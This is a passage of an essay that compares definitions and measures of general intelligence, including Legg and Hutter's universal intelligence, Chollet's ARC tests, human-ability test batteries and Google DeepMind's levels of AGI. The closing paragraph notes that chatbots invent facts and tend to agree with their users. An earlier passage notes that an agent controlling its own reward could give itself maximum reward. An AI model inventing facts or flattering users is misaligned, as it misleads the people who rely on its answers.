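Agent A is more intelligent in language 1 and agent B is more intelligent in language 2, although neither has changed its behaviour. The difference might be only that language 1 has a short command for tossing coins and language 2 has one for shuffling cards.

Hutter later proved with Jan Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that such reversals can be almost total. For any agent, even AIXI, we can design a language that penalises its first action. If the agent starts by pressing the left button, the language can give 99.9% of the weight to a game in which pressing left first earns nothing for ever, while any other first action earns the maximum. The agent then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The language can still describe every other computable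 environment, so it qualifies as a reference machine.

The same method can give a poor agent a high score. If a language gives nearly all the weight to a world that punishes every action, an agent that does nothing will score almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

### What the invariance theorem repairs

Legg and Hutter already knew that their measure depended on the reference machine. They were partly reassured by the *invariance theorem*, which limits how much K can change when the reference machine changes. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through a translator program. If the translator is *c* bits long, switching languages adds at most *c* bits to the shortest program for anything.

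This works well for measuring how complex a long string is. If the shortest program for a string has a billion bits, another thousand hardly matter. Leike and Hutter explain that it also works for prediction. An ideal predictor of a computable sequence makes only a limited number of extra mistakes if it starts with a different language.

But the intelligence score uses 2^(−K), so adding *c* bits divides a weight by 2^*c*. In the toy case, no program gets more than 4 bits longer, so every weight stays at least a sixteenth of its original size. The theorem therefore guarantees that A keeps at least a sixteenth of its score, but B can still overtake it. With a 100-bit translator, the guarantee would be practically useless.

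We also can't rely on experience to correct an agent's bad starting assumptions, although it does correct a predictor's. A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained, whatever she predicted, but someone who never opens a door doesn't find out what is behind it. Leike and Hutter show that if AIXI starts with a language in which leaving its routine probably means never getting any reward again, it will stick to the routine as long as the reward stays reasonably high. When predicting binary digits, it could keep getting only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

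The languages in these proofs are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter themselves say. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. They may be right, since changing the weights would barely lower the score of an agent that does well almost everywhere. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to derive one from the length of the programs each machine needs to imitate the others, but the calculation had no stable solution. We could insist on a language with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard machine.

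The measure can be anthropocentric because of the language chosen, even though the equation does not mention humans. If someone designed a language with short commands for human faces, speech and games, the measure would favour agents that are good at human tasks.

### Why not count every environment equally?

We could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Even with a finite number, equal weights would cause a problem described by the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Roughly, these theorems show that no method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem of a certain kind, with all problems counted equally.

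Suppose a test shows the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and asks for the next one. Among all possible sequences that begin this way, as many continue with 1 as with 0. If all these sequences count equally, a person who has spotted the pattern will on average do no better than one who guesses at random. Some critics have inferred from theorems that generalise this result that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't count all environments equally.

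That is correct, but it means that the definition depends heavily on the weights. If all environments had equal weight, there might be no difference in intelligence to measure, so we need a good reason for favouring simple environments in particular. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

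Legg and Hutter defend Occam's razor by saying that people generally consider it rational and that intelligence tests reward it. This is an odd defence for a measure meant to be independent of humans. They could say instead that expecting simple patterns has worked well in our universe. But this success would be a reason to weight environments by how often agents meet them, and program length may be a poor guide to how often they do.

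Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system can be general only relative to a set of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. In Majumdar's view, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless these are specified. Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the weighting can mean a system no longer counts as AGI.

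A label that depends on a threshold is especially sensitive to small changes in the mix of tasks. If AGI requires success on 90% of tasks and a system manages exactly 90%, making the tasks it fails slightly more common will disqualify it. An average score changes more gradually. If every score lies between 0 and 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can move the average by at most 0.01. But reasonable people may disagree about how to assign far more than 1% of the weight among tasks, which is a more serious problem for a measure like Υ.

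### Rewards, limits and aims

Universal intelligence treats every goal as earning reward. This still allows for varied goals, since an environment can give rewards for winning a game, solving a puzzle or finding food. But a low score may mean only that the agent didn't care about the reward, as an animal may not care about the mark in the mirror test. Legg and Hutter also admit that using rewards conflates the ability to solve a task with the ability to work out what the task is.

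They concede that rewards don't really come from the environment. When a person touches something hot, her own body produces the pain. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that turns events into rewards. They don't want the agent to control this system, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to taking drugs.

Melanie Mitchell objects more generally that intelligence cannot be separated from an agent's limits and aims. Robert Sternberg's definition, one of those Legg and Hutter collected, gives her some support. He defines successful intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, within your own society and culture, such as getting good grades or becoming a very good basketball player. Universal intelligence instead measures how well an agent would do at goals that somebody else sets, regardless of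 what the agent wants. This measure is much better suited to a machine whose job is to do what its users ask than to an animal with fixed interests of its own.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave limits on computing resources out of their measure. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. This is convincing about brain size but less so about time. If one student solves a problem in a minute and another needs a year, most people will think the first is more intelligent. The measure does reward agents that learn from few observations, but it sets no limit on how long they think between turns.

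Because the score depends only on behaviour, a version of Ned Block's lookup table that could deal with many environments would also score highly. Legg and Hutter accept this and say that they "simply do not care" how an agent succeeds. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by using a table of AIXI's actions for enough of the early turns. Anyone who agrees with Block that the table is not intelligent must reject Υ as a complete definition, though they could still use it to measure what an agent can achieve.

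### A quantity that nobody can calculate

No general method can calculate K. To know that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string, we would have to know that no shorter program will ever print it. Some shorter programs may still be running after a billion years, and Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. It is better to keep the definition and improve the tests.

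This is a good reply, but people who want to compare real systems still need a test. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building one is not straightforward. A common solution is to replace K with *Levin complexity*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-2 logarithms, a 10-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps has a total of 50, while a 30-bit program that does the same job in 2¹⁰ steps has a total of 40. The longer program therefore counts as the simpler description. Programs that run forever no longer matter, because their total would be infinite.

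José Hernández-Orallo used this idea in the late 1990s for the *C-test*, which asks people or machines to complete sequences of letters. The sequence *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9 and continues with *m*. The sequence *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has a complexity of 12 and continues with *g*, because it alternates between *a, c, e, g* and *a, z, y, x*. In every question, one answer fits a much simpler pattern than the others, which makes the choice of language less important. But the C-test measures only the ability to find patterns, not to act on them, and a fairly simple program can do well on such questions. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) returns to the C-test with LLMs as the reference point.

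### A test for anyone, at any speed

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to design a test for any human, animal, machine or extraterrestrial, whether brilliant or inept, fast or slow. An examiner could stop the test at any time and get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run.

They could not simply pick environments using the weights in Υ. By their estimate, the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was bad at simple things would get a low score. The imagined theorem-prover might also score low if the tasks it fails, such as following a rope, have short programs.

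Long programs don't guarantee hard tasks either. Suppose an environment has a difficult part that an agent can reach only by choosing correctly between two actions 20 times in a row. An agent that chooses at random has about a one in a million chance of getting there, so nearly all such agents will see only the easy part.

We can learn nothing about an agent from many other environments, for example because they give it the same reward whatever it does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require that an agent's actions can always affect its rewards. Ordinary draughts breaks this rule, since a player may reach a position where every move loses. It could satisfy the rule if players scored more for losing after 45 moves than for losing after 25.

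They also adapt the difficulty of the environments to the agent and give complex environments more influence than Υ does. These changes are sensible, and none is based on what humans can do. But each is a decision about what to count, and each departs from the original equation.

### Twenty people against a simple program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of this test to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, and to a program called *Q-learning*. Q-learning is a standard program that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and corrects the table after every turn.

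In each game, a player moves between cells on a screen. Two other symbols move through the same cells in a repeating pattern. One, which the researchers call Good, leaves positive rewards behind, and the other, Evil, leaves negative ones. The player has to find out which is which and then work out where Good will go next. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a player who moves at random can expect to average 0.

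The researchers tried not to help or hinder people unfairly. They chose neutral symbols, so that nobody could recognise Evil by a skull and crossbones, but showed rewards with arrows that were easy to understand. Each test had seven games, each with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 turns. They generated 20 tests and gave each one to a different person and to the program.

The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both tended to earn less reward when the symbols moved in more complex patterns, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. This suggests that the test measured something real.

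Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say that they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent at all, and that the test was probably not general enough. Q-learning had some advantages, since they had tried 400 combinations of its two settings and kept the best one, but they mainly blame the choice of environments. Favouring short programs produces very simple games, which give players little opportunity to build on earlier knowledge or deal with other agents that respond to them.

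The same kind of test had ranked machines sensibly. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) found that in one game of 10,000 turns, a random program averaged about 0 and Q-learning about 0.63. A program that followed Good whenever it was in reach scored about 0.5, and one that could see where Good would move next scored about 0.83. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that a test may work among people or among machines but still fail to measure both on one scale. Psychologists would call this a failure of measurement invariance, and it occurred even though the tasks were generated from mathematics.

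One could object that the researchers rejected the test only because people didn't outscore Q-learning. If a universal test must rank humans well above Q-learning before anyone will trust it, humans are still the standard. The researchers could answer that people can learn languages, run laboratories and write programs like Q-learning, all of which involve achieving goals in environments. A test that leaves out everything of this kind is based on a bad sample of tasks.

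However, such environments would presumably need long programs, so they would have very little weight in Υ. Even a perfect estimate of Υ might therefore not rank people far above a simple learning program, as Legg and Hutter had themselves suggested. We would then have to accept the result or change the weights, and the obvious reason to change them would be that we already know people are more intelligent than Q-learning.

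Checking a test of intelligence against humans seems reasonable, much as someone might check a new thermometer in boiling water without supposing that temperature has anything special to do with water. But we can also check a thermometer against ice, molten metal and other thermometers. We have few clear cases of intelligence apart from humans and other animals, so a test that works for humans could still be wrong about a very unfamiliar machine.

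### Keeping the measure or replacing it

Some researchers use universal intelligence to think about progress without trying to calculate scores. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI, artificial superintelligence and finally AIXI on a continuum of scores, and treats this as a reason not to define exact thresholds between them. The continuum helps explain how a machine could be far more capable than any human. But AIXI has the highest score only if it is measured with the same reference machine it uses itself, so the continuum's end point also depends on the choice of reference machine.

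In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) argues that we need a different definition because existing ones are too anthropocentric to compare people with machines. He judges six of them by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that scientists should replace a vague everyday concept with one that is exact, simple and fruitful, but still similar to the original. Biologists did this with "fish" when they stopped applying the word to whales. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but unrelated to what people meant by the word.

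Chen proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. This definition doesn't mention humans either. But a system may be excellent at predicting the weather and hopeless at predicting what people will do, so we would still have to decide which predictions matter and what counts as a benefit. And because Carnap requires a new definition to keep some similarity to the everyday concept, we would still have to check it against people's existing judgements about intelligence.

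Legg and Hutter proved that intelligence can be defined without reference to human brains, bodies or scores. But their definition still depends on a reference machine, a rule for rewards and a decision to ignore thinking time, none of which is mathematically required. Someone who gives extra weight to tasks that matter to humans, or who limits the tasks to ones that suit human background knowledge, as François Chollet does in his measure of intelligence, is making the same kind of choice. That choice needs a justification, and so does giving extra weight to tasks with short programs.

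## Should general intelligence be defined by what humans can do?

Some researchers accept that every measure of intelligence favours some tasks over others, and they deliberately favour the tasks that people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the human mind because humans are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. Researchers can also test people, but they cannot test anything in every computable environment. When Google DeepMind published a human-based scale, the newsletter Import AI (2023) suggested that policymakers could refer to it because human performance is measurable.

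Comparisons with people also matter in employment and in lawsuits. An employer considering replacing her translators with a program wants to know whether it translates as well as they do. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe a proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, to call AI "transformative" once it could get hired, without revealing that it was AI, for half of all jobs, weighted by money. They also report that Elon Musk claims in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

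However, "as good as humans" could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average or all of humanity. Most adults know no Finnish, so a program could translate Finnish better than a random adult and still be useless. Three well-known proposals deal with this problem in different ways and, as Aguilera Briones points out, they measure different things.

### Learning a lot from a little

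In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI trained a program called Five on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

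Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system's score on each task is:

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the part of the solution that the system has before it starts. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while practising. *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that nobody could derive from the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles all the practice cases. Chollet measures all of these as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and averages the scores over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose three systems end up equally skilled at a task, and we give that skill a value of 1. With invented figures, their scores might be:

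| | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Program with most of the answer built in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need the same information several times, and each exposure counts. Unlike universal intelligence, this measure gives Ned Block's table of conversations a score of zero, because its programmers supplied every reply in advance and the table never has to generalise.

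Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate universal intelligence. Chollet proposes instead to test systems on new tasks that require only the knowledge people are born with. He takes his list of this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a psychological theory. According to the theory, infants expect the world to contain solid, lasting objects, some of which pursue goals. They also have a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry. The tests cannot use words, arrows or pictures of cats, because understanding these requires learned knowledge. Many other animals seem to share the knowledge on Chollet's list, so it is less specific to humans than it sounds.

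Chollet argues that intelligence, including human intelligence, is always relative to some range of tasks. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the *longest* route. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running in the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they would be no use on the surface of Venus. He concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", because the human range of tasks is the only one we can meaningfully assess at present. But his argument shows only that we need *some* range of tasks, and the human range is necessary only until we learn how to assess another.

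### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's ARC tests put this idea into practice. The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are puzzles about coloured grids. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that the best models solve almost all of ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. When Chollet (2026) introduced the benchmark, people could solve every game and the leading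 AI systems scored below 1%. In July, the best verified score was still only 7.78%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% by September. The table also includes the later results Faisal gives.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
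| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the provider's features, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and can compress a long history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how these features affected an earlier model. The standard set-up lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms, but it is worse for comparing models with people, who could remember their earlier thinking. Letting a model keep its reasoning removes this disadvantage without giving it any information about the game.

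With these features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize tested roughly 500 members of the public, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. Yet ARC Prize does not call the model AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize had already warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

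A high score on ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't measure a model's intelligence by Chollet's own formula, because the test counts what a player experiences during a game but not what it knew beforehand. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes should not take it, and an LLM has already learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it about games and puzzles. People also bring decades of experience, though they have read far less text. GPT-6 Astra clearly learns these games in fewer moves than most people, but we don't know how much of this is due to earlier learning.

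### A battery of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, they adapt tests of the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence. They score AI in ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and count a total of 100% as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
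|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory storage means learning something new and keeping it, such as the plot of a film or a user's preferences. Both models scored zero on it. These results date from October 2025 and predate all the models in the ARC-AGI-3 table.

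GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. According to Faisal, Levent Alpöge has since worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but a model that can do this still gets the same 10%. The imagined theorem-prover would likewise gain nothing from its new theorems and would lose marks for the rope. This scoring is reasonable if we want to know whether a machine can do everything an educated adult can, but it doesn't measure how far the machine surpasses one.

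The choice of domains is harder to defend. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory domains of the human model. They do this to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Yet they test whether a system can keep a musical beat, speak in a natural voice and move a mouse pointer quickly. They also include English punctuation and a separate topic on American history, so an adult very well educated in Nairobi or Osaka might lose marks.

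Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities because a system might pass broader tasks by compensating for a weakness. For example, a model that could not store memories might search a written record of everything its user had said. Someone studying human-like memory should treat this as a workaround. But if the model always found the right entry and used it sensibly, a user who wanted her preferences remembered would have little reason to care that it was a workaround.

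### Which people, and how many of them?

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal, treats performance and generality as separate dimensions. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th (*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo was a Virtuoso system, but a narrow one because it played only Go. The general systems of 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale has several grades of performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general" (reported in *Defining AI Agents*, 2026).

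The phrase "skilled adults" is also a problem. If it means people who have the skill in question, a Competent AGI must translate as well as the median translator, program as well as the median programmer, and so on for most tasks. No human being can do this, so no person would qualify as a Competent general intelligence, even though the scale takes people as its reference point.

Google DeepMind's researchers chose a more modest comparison in 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Everyone would take the same tests under the same conditions, including access to the same tools. The tests would cover ten faculties:

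- perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning and memory
- reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine the other eight

The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for three invented systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce. They judge what a system can do, not how it does it, so a searchable record could count as memory. They admit that their list leaves out some abilities that AI systems already have, such as sensing distance with lasers.

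They say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". Suppose we apply this standard to people, and that scores on each faculty follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two faculties, which is about typical for human mental tests. Then only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten faculties. The other ten people would have significant cognitive weaknesses, even though they are part of the population we are comparing machines with. A score below the median is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, though a score below almost everybody's would be stronger evidence.

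### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

A more basic objection is that humans are not general in the first place. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that it is circular to define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of generality. In the paper's view, evolution made us specialists in surviving in the physical world. Walking seems easy to us and chess seems hard because our ancestors needed to walk, but chess is much easier than walking for computers.

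Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. Writing a program that plays far better than Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

This is a useful warning against assuming that the best human performance must be close to the best possible. But "good" nearly always involves a comparison. If Carlsen is bad at chess because programs beat him, today's programs will become bad at chess when better ones appear. The example is also about skill at a single task. Generality is the range of tasks someone can do, so a person who is mediocre at a hundred tasks is more general than a program that is perfect at one.

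The charge of circularity is more serious. If "general" just means "able to do what humans can do", then humans are general by definition, and we learn nothing about them by saying so. To avoid this, we need a sense of "general" that humans could have failed to satisfy. Chollet's comparison with fitness suggests one. People can play the piano and solve linear algebra problems, although they did not evolve to do either. A species that could do only what it had evolved to do would be less general than we are.

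Chollet calls this generality "in a limited sense". The phrase is coherent, although Goldfeder and colleagues consider it a contradiction in terms. A hospital can be called general without treating every possible illness, because it treats a much wider range than an eye clinic does.

### Unlimited time and paper

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that people who make such arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to Goldfeder and colleagues. Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis and Musk say that the brain is general in the same sense as a *Turing machine*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. They argue that a brain could likewise learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

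This view has some merit. A person with a rulebook and enough paper, like John Searle in his Chinese room thought experiment, could in principle follow any program by hand. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Humans could learn only a tiny share of all possible rules. Suppose a panel has 40 switches, and a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to every way of setting them. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise the answers. There are 2⁴⁰ settings, about 1.1 trillion, and hearing one answer per second would take about 35,000 years. A good laptop could store all the answers in 137 gigabytes. But with 300 switches, there would be more answers than particles in the observable universe, and no computer could store them either.

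Both sides therefore set a test that doesn't distinguish humans from much else. The laptop could also compute anything if it had unlimited time and memory, and under real limits neither people nor machines can master more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. We usually want to know how many kinds of task a system can learn within a reasonable time, which is a matter of degree. Humans do far better than Deep Blue by that standard, though they may not do well compared with future machines.

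### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, or SAI. An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure SAI by how fast a system learns. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's idea, but they reject the word "general" and his insistence on comparing progress with human intelligence.

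Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to do best, because a system with limited resources must divide them among its tasks, and training on one task can interfere with another. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does nothing else. But recent general-purpose models have managed some very different tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and also completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. A specialist might still do either job better or more cheaply. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts. This makes their prediction hard to test, since they could describe any successful generalist as a collection of specialised parts.

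Whether a system learns faster than people also depends on what we measure. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people, but we could instead count hours, money or electricity. ARC Prize estimates that a human tester's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

The definition also still measures AI against humans. To find out whether a system can exceed humans at *any task humans can do*, we would need a list of human tasks and a record of how well people do them. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but their own definition has the same problem. They could reply that we need to measure the speed of learning only on a sample of new tasks, but then we would have to decide which sample would be fair.

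Under the definition, tasks beyond human ability count only if they have "utility". This excludes pointless tasks, such as memorising patternless rules about switches. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible meanings of utility but deliberately leave the choice open. Under either meaning, which tasks count depends on human interests.

Choosing tasks based on human interests is different from limiting them to what humans can do. For example, many people need to know the shape of a complicated protein, but nobody can work it out in their head.

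This is reasonable for a research goal, because engineers have to decide what to build, and people's needs are a good reason to build one thing rather than another. But usefulness to us can't be part of what intelligence is. If the inhabitants of a distant planet were brilliant at solving problems that mattered to them but not to us, our having no use for their solutions would not make them less intelligent.

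### Measuring engines in horses

The engineer James Watt rated his steam engines in horsepower because many of his customers were using horses. A mine owner could then estimate how many horses an engine would replace. People could use the unit without believing that real power had to come from horses, or that an engine had to be built like one.

A human yardstick for AI can work in the same way. Shane Legg helped to define universal intelligence without reference to humans, and he also co-wrote *Levels of AGI* and its 2026 successor. This is consistent, because one can think that intelligence has no essential connection with humans and still find it useful to know which human tasks a machine can do. Chollet, too, says that his definition is meant to be useful for research, not to be the one true definition of intelligence.

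But physicists can define power without mentioning horses, as work done per unit of time, and then convert horsepower into that measure. Nobody has an equally accepted definition of intelligence to convert "human-level" into, so it is easy to mistake the human measure for intelligence itself. For example, a score of 57% on the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues is a little over half the marks on a list of human abilities, but it can easily be misread as a little over half of general intelligence.

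The mistake could have practical consequences. Suppose a government decides to regulate AI only when a system scores 100%. A system with no long-term memory and a poor sense of rhythm might never reach that score, yet be better than any human at breaking into computer networks. An employer who wanted to replace an educated adult would be right to care about the missing points, but the government should have tested for the ability it feared.

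## Can systems with different strengths be ranked on one scale?

An AI system can be far better than people at one thing and far worse at another, so it isn't obvious where it belongs on a single scale of intelligence. People often talk as if there were such a scale, running from insects through humans to future machines. This treats intelligence like engine power, where an engineer can rank any two engines even if one drives a pump and the other a train.

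### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this picture the *linear model* and find it in the work of several well-known writers on AI. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil described "narrow AI" as software that performs a specific function at least as well as people do. It ranks below people because it can do little else. Kurzweil expected developers to broaden it until it had humanlike abilities. Nick Bostrom expects AI to pass the human level and become *superintelligence*, which greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this last stage could be explosive, because designing machines is intellectual work, and a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines.

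The linear model ranks systems by intelligence without predicting how fast AI will improve. But anyone who predicts that AI's intelligence will grow exponentially assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale and plotted against time.

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepts a single scale of intelligence but criticises how people usually imagine it. In everyday life, the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He thinks these two are at almost the same point, because their brains have the same parts, and that a chimpanzee is much further away. This is a fair warning against mistaking the human range for the whole range. However, he measures the distances by how much the designs of the brains differ, and a difference in design doesn't place one brain above another. An octopus's brain differs from ours far more than a mouse's does, but we can't infer from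 this which of the two animals is more intelligent.

### When chess stopped counting

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that "human level" is a shifting standard, and their first example is chess. People once regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect, but decided it was not enough once machines had mastered it. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly joked that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works.

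There was a good reason to stop using chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue, although doing so is probably sometimes evasion. People had used the test because they assumed that anything able to play chess brilliantly would need abilities that were useful elsewhere too. Deep Blue showed that this was false, since it could only play chess. A doctor would be justified in the same way if she stopped relying on a blood test after finding that it was positive for many healthy patients.

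When someone rejects a test that a machine has passed, they may have learned that the test was flawed, or they may be evading the result. To tell which, we can ask them what the test was supposed to reveal and whether the machine lacks it. This is easy to answer for Deep Blue, but much harder for someone who dismisses a new mathematical proof without naming anything the system can't do. We can also ask when they raised the doubt. ARC Prize warned about perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 before any model had come close to one, so nobody can say it invented the doubt to deny a machine credit.

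Someone may also keep chess as a test of intelligence for people while dropping it for machines. This can be consistent, because skill at chess may be a sign of wider abilities in people even though it wasn't in Deep Blue. It becomes a double standard if the person demands wider abilities from machines but would call a human intelligent without them.

So a shift in a standard is a weak objection to it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's other complaints are more serious. They ask why apes aren't the standard for general intelligence, since apes presumably have it despite being bad at spelling. They also point out that humans learn language easily but are poor at abstract logic, so a human standard emphasises whatever our species happens to do well. An employer who wants to replace human workers has a reason to use a human standard anyway, but someone who wants to know how intelligent a system is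 in general has no such reason.

### Savants and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider has questioned whether AI must pass through a human-like stage. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) uses the term *strict AGI* for a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. She argues that chatbots are general intelligences of another kind, because they combine information from many subjects and from text and images. She calls them *savant systems* because they have extreme abilities and significant deficits relative to humans. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they invent facts and tend to agree with whatever their users believe.

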